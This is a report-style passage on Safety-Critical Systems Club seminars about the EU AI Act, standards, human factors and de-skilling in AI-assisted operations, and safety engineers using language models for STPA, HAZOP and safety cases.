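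Hampton also records "a reversal of the burden of proof", from victims having to prove that a product was defective to manufacturers having to prove that it worked correctly. He places this remark after the AI Act's requirements but doesn't say which law makes this change. The remark seems inconsistent with other parts of his report, because victims would have fewer difficulties if manufacturers had to prove everything. De Bruyne went on to mention the difficulties that the burden of proof causes for victims of AI harm, and a later speaker, Karin Rudolph, said that it is hard to prove that a defect in an AI system caused an injury.

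Laws can also shift the burden of proof only partly, through a rebuttable presumption. Once the victim establishes certain facts, the court presumes a defect or a causal link, which the manufacturer can try to disprove. A manufacturer without good records of how its system was behaving is in a weak position once the presumption applies. Under a full reversal, it would be in that position in every case.

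Rudolph, who founded the consultancy Collective Intelligence, spoke about accountability more broadly. Her examples of unclear responsibility were misleading chatbots and crashes involving autonomous vehicles. In her abstract for the Club's programme, she warned that technical decisions and a lack of ethical oversight can have legal consequences for engineers. She compared ethical theories based on consequences, rules and character, and described a dilemma about self-driving cars. People accept that a car should sacrifice its occupant to save 20 pedestrians, unless they are the occupant, though few real crashes offer such a clear choice.

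She then turned to general-purpose AI. The EU's Code of Practice for developers of these models focuses on reducing risk throughout a model's life. Rudolph was concerned that nobody can fully predict which capabilities will emerge in a model, which makes its wider risks hard to assess. Rules designed for narrow systems now also have to cover general models and agents that act by themselves.

Engineers who build on general-purpose models get less help from standards. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, and that the code gives no presumption of conformity. A company that puts another firm's language model into a medical device therefore has no harmonised standard to cite for the model.

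### Safety plans and training data

Thor Myklebust of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF spoke about safety plans, which set out how a team will do its safety work. He has co-written a book on combining them with agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles. He and his colleague Dorthea Vatn proposed in their abstract that teams align the plan closely with the safety case to stay compliant as the software and the rules change.

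Myklebust said that safety plans and safety cases for AI components were still at an early stage. Teams struggle to define the system, find biases and outliers in training data, and control what subcontractors do. They also use a growing number of tools that nobody has qualified for safety work. He expected the Act to change because parties interpreted it differently. The EU has since made at least one such change, rewriting the definition of a safety component because providers could not tell from the old one whether their systems qualified.

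The law also limits the data a system can learn from. Isabella Ferrari, a law professor at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, divided training data into four groups: open data, data that needs permission, illegally scraped data and confidential company data. She discussed the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. For cars, she suggested that developers could avoid privacy problems by training on synthetic images from video games instead of pictures of real streets. This might make the safety argument harder, because developers would need evidence that a network trained on a game also recognises real pedestrians.

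### How long will it take?

The closing discussion began with aviation's lack of a recognised way to certify AI. Someone said this was because existing standards don't account for AI's non-deterministic behaviour, though the lack of a written specification is probably the deeper problem. The European Parliament and Council have since amended seven articles of the EU's civil aviation law, so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those articles. The amendments don't set out how an aircraft maker should prove that a neural network is safe.

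Hampton reports a consensus that clarity on regulation and standards would take three to four years. Counting from the seminar, that would be between October 2028 and October 2029, and all the high-risk rules should apply by then. If the estimate is right, companies will have to comply before they know exactly what the rules require.

Participants also said that standards typically take about ten years, and laws even longer. The quality management standard took less than three and a half years from the Commission's request for it to its citation, but it may not be typical. Quality management was a mature field long before AI, whereas researchers are still working out how to measure a model's uncertainty. Hoedemaekers doubted that standards could keep up with the technology, and Rudolph pointed out that AI systems are starting to interact with one another, which adds more complexity.

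### The British talks

The AI Act isn't British law, but British firms that sell high-risk systems in the EU must follow it. The Club had covered legal and ethical frameworks 18 months before Brussels, at its April 2024 seminar in London. The programme lists "Demystifying AI" by Dai Davis of the law firm Percy Crow Davis. George Mason of the consultancy Frazer-Nash was to give an overview of what "safe AI" means, covering legislation, techniques and remaining challenges. Zoë Porter of the University of York was to present "A framework for the equitable safety of AI-based systems". The word "equitable" suggests an interest in how risk is shared as well as in the total risk.

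By November 2026, the British speakers were concentrating on who provides assurance and who judges it. In an abstract published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, argued that no single organisation can assure AI alone. People now expect evidence of security, accountability and fairness as well as safety. Providing it takes standards, tools, skilled people and services that work together, and Burr planned to map where the UK falls short. He also asked how Britain can assure AI infrastructure that other countries build. All four of Burton's remedies would be harder to apply to such infrastructure, because an outside assessor may not know what data a model was trained on or when its developer last changed it. Burr planned to show tools for assuring systems that keep changing after deployment, and an open database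 of assurance techniques.

Andrew White of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, gave the last talk that day, "Decision making on the adequacy of assurance and the role of regulation". The Club published no abstract for it. SACE and Burton's remedies leave it to someone else to decide whether assurance is adequate.

Ranj Zuhdi of SDLC Compliance, who has worked in the medical device industry, noted in his abstract that hundreds of devices with AI have reached the market while regulation is still adapting. He argued that regulatory approval does not guarantee trust. Clinicians can rarely see the evidence gathered before a device was approved, and there is little data on how devices perform after approval.

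Most of these tools officially only support a clinician's decision, which makes it less clear who is accountable. Zuhdi asked how much of the risk manufacturers can pass to users "in the name of human oversight". If a tool marks a scan as clear and the radiologist agrees, but the patient has a tumour, the radiologist formally made the decision. But a radiologist who doesn't know how often the tool misses small tumours has little basis for judging when to overrule it.

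## How does AI change the work of operators and safety engineers?

A radiologist who approves an AI tool's reading of a scan is still responsible for it, but checking a reading takes different skills from making one. The Club's June 2025 seminar covered how such changes affect safety culture, the shared habits and values that determine how an organisation weighs safety against other goals. One question on the SCSC event page, *How Safety Culture has to Change With AI*, was whether AI erodes people's skills so far that they can no longer truly hold operational responsibility.

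Safety engineers face a similar problem when they use large language models (LLMs) to draft hazard analyses and safety cases, because their job also becomes checking a machine's work.

### The operator as fallback

Michael Wright, a psychologist who chaired the Club's Safety Culture Working Group until 2024, wrote in his abstract that people in a good safety culture take accountability for their decisions and feel that they own their systems of work. He was concerned about what happens to that feeling when someone is only nominally responsible for a system that makes its own decisions, or that processes the information before anyone sees it. For example, a control-room operator who sees three alarms ranked by software, instead of 40 raw ones, still decides how to respond, but only to the alarms the software selected.

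According to Menon's report in SCSC's *How Safety Culture has to Change with AI* (2025), Wright also spoke of the risks of de-skilling, over-reliance, loss of trust and systems that learn the wrong lessons. He said that people perform badly in monitoring roles, and described accidents in which the person who was supposed to be watching had disengaged.

Paul Traub, a consultant with more than 35 years' experience in human factors (the study of how people work with machines and organisations), attributed this partly to operators drifting "out of the loop" as a machine takes over more of a task. They lose situational awareness, the understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They may not even know how much of the work the machine is doing.

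Operators also get less practice as the machine improves. Suppose an operator works 1,600 hours a year with a system that needs a human to take over once every 1,000 hours. The operator will take over once or twice a year. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, the operator will take over about once every six years, probably in a hard case that the machine couldn't handle.

Safety rules still often rely on the operator. In Brussels, Dorthea Vatn of SINTEF called operators the ultimate fallback when automation fails. According to Hampton's report, she said that Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires people to keep ultimate control of AI in safety-critical settings. Legal authority to intervene can't keep operators alert for six years between emergencies, however. Jane Fenn had criticised this reliance on operators at the September 2024 seminar. According to SCSC's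 *Safety Systems* (2025), she said designers had too often provided operational safety by simply handing control back to a person, however alert that person might be.

Wright thought AI might excel at monitoring, which suggests reversing the roles so that the person does the work and the software checks for mistakes. This would keep the person in practice but give up much of the labour saving that makes automation attractive.

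Traub's answer was to match the level of automation more carefully to the task, choosing from the many levels between full human control and full autonomy. He wants organisations to have an automation policy that shapes the design from the start. Designers would analyse the tasks and likely errors, identify the critical tasks and the points where people might fail, and then decide how much to automate. He based his policy process and checklist on defence systems and commercial aviation. Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but most car owners never do, so a level of automation that suits a cockpit may not suit a car.

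Standards give designers little help with human factors. *Human factors in the age of AI* (Vatn and Myklebust, 2026), in the Club's May 2026 newsletter, notes that the next edition of IEC 61508 refers more clearly to AI and cybersecurity, but that its treatment of human factors is still limited and largely implicit. A team could follow the standard closely and still build a system that its operator can't take over in time.

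### Team-mates and blame

Paul Leach, head of human factors at the Rail Safety and Standards Board, presented principles for AI on the railways. His team reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and refined the list through repeated internal reviews. The principles include supporting human strengths instead of sidelining them, treating the AI as a team-mate rather than a tool, and looking for ethical problems from the start. This is a reasonable way to collect expert opinion, but it does not test whether following the principles reduces accidents.

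Leach also distinguished work as people do it from work as managers imagine it. A procedure may require a signaller to read every alert before acknowledging it, but the signaller may clear alerts in batches on a busy night. If designers rely on the procedure, their safety argument will include a check that signallers sometimes skip.

The idea of AI as a team-mate is in tension with a point audience members stressed in the closing discussion, that AI should not be treated as if it were human. The comparison may encourage designers to think about how the person and the machine will share information. But a machine can't be held responsible for a mistake as a human team-mate can, so the comparison becomes misleading when something goes wrong.

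Adam Johns, an aviation safety consultant at Marsh, spoke about just culture, a way of handling errors in which people can report them without unfair blame but remain accountable. He said that accountability is not the same as blame, and asked in his abstract how to be fair to operators who act "with or under the influence of AI".

Suppose one air traffic controller rejects a correct recommendation from an AI system and another accepts a wrong one. If managers punish the first and excuse the second, their staff will learn to accept whatever the system recommends, and human oversight will become a formality. It would be fairer to judge each controller on what they could have known at the time. As Johns pointed out, complex and opaque systems make accountability harder to work out.

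Johns also asked whether people will feel safe to speak when an AI "teammate" might be listening, transcribing or learning from them. If a company records conversations to learn about hazards, its staff might stop mentioning them.

Kathy Syfret, a Royal Air Force engineer officer who works on the A400M transport aircraft, described how AI could help predict when parts will fail, plan maintenance around reliability and manage the supply chain. She cited the Haddon-Cave report on the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 to show that an organisation can change its culture to improve safety. In her abstract she noted that the armed forces accept more or less risk as operational needs change, which puts particular pressure on decisions. She also planned to discuss how AI might change training and the way technicians gain experience. If software diagnoses the routine faults, junior technicians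 may see too few of them to recognise an unusual one.

Some evidence of de-skilling comes from medicine. Vatn and Myklebust argue that relying on AI can reduce people's own performance, and they cite a study of colonoscopy at several centres. The study was observational, so other causes may have contributed, and nobody at the seminar is reported to have offered similar data on aircraft technicians.

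### The workplace around the machine

Mark Sujan gave a talk called "Human-Centred Healthcare AI" at the April 2024 seminar. In a University of York article, he describes a nurse who checks an infusion pump and also uses the visit to find out how the patient is really feeling. A pump that adjusts itself could make the visit unnecessary, and the hospital would lose that conversation even if the pump worked correctly. To support the design of an autonomous pump, Sujan and his colleagues modelled the current and future systems with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps how activities vary and affect one another.

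Kate Preston of the University of York argued in September 2024 that developers still give too little attention to these interactions. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects that York's assurance programme had supported. Seven were in health and social care, and the others ranged from cars and ships to fruit picking. They found that only one project, on AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. Its researchers used observations and interviews to study the people, their tasks, their tools, the organisation, the physical surroundings and the external environment.

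Another project developed a neural network to predict how drivers would take back control of a car. Its team described the framework as human-centred, but Preston and colleagues thought it looked too narrowly at the driver and the machine. They noted that shipping operators may move ashore to supervise several automated vessels, which can leave them overloaded, less skilled and feeling displaced.

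The count of one in 22 depends on a strict definition. The paper's table describes a medication project as focusing on the clinical system instead of the technology. The reviewers also didn't measure whether projects that skipped the wider analysis produced less safe systems. Still, they were criticising work supported by their own university's programme, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

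Vatn applied the same broad view to explainability, the ability to tell people how an AI system reaches its outputs. In her doctoral research with a Norwegian renewable energy company, she found that this takes expertise and ways for people to learn from each other, as well as technical tools. An explanation that satisfies a developer may mean nothing to a technician who has to decide whether to stop a turbine. Because models and users' needs keep changing, Vatn thinks organisations have to keep developing explainability. She and Myklebust conclude that AI specialists need to work with users throughout a system's life, because user testing no longer has a clear end point. This would be expensive, and a company that buys a finished product may not have access to the specialists who built it.

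### Engineers who use language models

Ben Fulford, a safety consultant at the engineering firm BMT, told the June 2025 seminar that there are also risks in not using AI. He said that AI adds most value when experienced people use it for complex jobs or inexperienced people use it for simple ones. An expert can recognise a bad suggestion about a complex system, while a beginner with a simple task has less to get wrong. But beginners become experts partly by doing simple tasks, so Syfret's question about experience also applies to safety engineers.

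His main example used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as problems of control as well as of broken parts. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, and ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a command, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or apply it for the wrong length of time. For example, it is dangerous for a train's controller to open the doors at speed or fail to open them in a fire. Finally, the analysts look for what could cause these unsafe commands, such as a faulty speed sensor.

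Fulford reported that experts working with generative AI produced a better STPA than either did alone. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because Menon's report doesn't say how many experts took part or who judged the results, and Fulford developed BMT's own AI tool. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) supports part of his claim, because it found weaknesses in the STPA and FRAM analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini each carried out alone. The study didn't test experts and AI together.

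To get better answers, BMT's framework requires six things in every prompt:

- **Context:** the system and its surroundings, such as a commuter train with powered doors.
- **Role:** the job the answer is for, such as a rail safety engineer's.
- **Question:** what the user wants to know.
- **Format:** for example, a table of hazards and causes.
- **Tone:** for example, formal and brief.
- **Template:** a sample of what a good answer looks like.

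BMT's tool combines this framework with a knowledge graph, a store of facts and the links between them. Better prompts probably make the output more relevant and easier to use, but they don't make it true. Fulford himself warned that ChatGPT is built to produce plausible answers rather than true ones.

At the same seminar, Wright described asking Microsoft Copilot for an essay on AI and safety culture, which he and the audience estimated was about 70% right. He said the difficulty is working out which parts are right. Suppose an LLM writes a hazard table with 100 rows, of which 30 are wrong. An engineer has to check every row, and one who catches 90% of the errors will still miss three. Checking the rows also won't reveal a hazard that the model left out. The 70% was a rough guess about one essay, and newer models would probably do better. But fewer errors might make checking harder, because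 a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake is in the same position as an operator who rarely has to take over.

Mike Parsons had tried something similar in September 2024, when he asked ChatGPT how to deploy an AI system safely. ChatGPT gave a reasonable list that included robustness, testing and planning for failures. The audience quickly saw that each item hid a difficult problem that the answer did nothing to solve.

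### Can a language model do a HAZOP?

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is older than STPA. The chemical industry adopted it widely after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. A team with experience in several disciplines works through a design section by section, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "more pressure" in a pipe, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards exist.

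In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the Club's 2026 symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an LLM could support the early stages of a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), using a portable water production system as their case study. They divided the task into several prompts, gave the model worked examples, and prompted it to reason in steps. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The abstract says that caution is still required in places, but it doesn't give the experts' scores.

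A separate study, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, tested four LLMs. All four scored above 86% for similarity to a reference analysis, and the cheapest cost about one US cent per worksheet. But only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, so even at 37%, no more than 13 would be valid. This strongly supports Fulford's warning about plausible text, at least for models working without an expert.

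The models also suggested procedural safeguards far more often than engineered ones. For high pressure, a procedural safeguard might be an instruction to watch a gauge, and an engineered one might be a relief valve. An engineer who accepted such suggestions uncritically would give the operator another monitoring task.

### The 2026 workshop and safety cases

The Safety-Critical Systems Club announced four morning talks for the June 2026 workshop, with titles that mixed encouragement and caution. Alan Simpson of the consultancy Ebeni was to cover principles, pitfalls and the engineer's changing role, and Rudi Hennessy of NHS England was to speak about "practical gains, real risks". Paul Hampton's talk was called "The Unreliable Guru", and Fulford's was to move from better prompts to building tools.

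In the afternoon, delegates could choose from exercises in three half-hour rounds. They could analyse the hazards of a fictional rail inspection drone, or of AI that listens to medical consultations or writes discharge summaries. They could also build up a technical description in stages, analyse a 2008 air accident, compete to write the best prompt, or make an app with the coding tool Cursor. In the last round, groups could create a "board of advisors" of AI personas. Such a board may suggest useful questions, but if one model plays all the personas, they may share blind spots. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

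Ollie James-Knight of the firm SQEP discussed using LLMs in safety cases in November 2026. In his abstract for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, he argued that safety engineers' hesitation about AI may be limiting their ability to keep pace. Safety cases are already slow and expensive to produce, and autonomous systems will add large volumes of evidence. He drew on his work in aerospace and his master's research to list the benefits of LLMs, including speed and finding arguments that people have missed. He also warned of fabrications, omissions and "quiet failures" that could weaken a safety case without anyone noticing.

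The risk probably depends on how engineers use the model. If they ask it for reasons to doubt a claim, a false objection will waste some of their time, but if they ask it to write the supporting argument, a false statement could help put an unsafe system into service. Asking for objections therefore seems the better place to start, as long as nobody treats the model's list as complete. James-Knight planned to conclude with the importance of defensibility. This would probably mean that engineers can justify to an assessor both what the model produced and how they checked it.

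Companies also have to control which tools their staff use. At the Club's October 2026 event, Hugues Bonnin of the car supplier AUMOVIO was to discuss how new standards deal with evaluating AI-based tools and qualifying them, which means showing that a tool is dependable enough for its task. Iain Bowes of the certification firm TÜV SÜD had a talk on moving "From Shadow AI to Trusted AI", according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Shadow AI is AI that staff use without their employer's approval. If an engineer pastes an unapproved chatbot's answer into a hazard log, the assessor has no way of knowing that it needs extra scrutiny.

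People who give talks about AI tools may be keener on them than most of their colleagues. O’Neil, Lock and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *Preliminary Findings of Practitioner’s Perspectives on AI Adoption in Engineering Processes*, an exploratory study of the views of engineering practitioners in Britain and the United States. It covered the use of AI in engineering processes, including those for safety-critical applications. They hoped the study would encourage the safety community to develop the skills to judge proposals for using AI.
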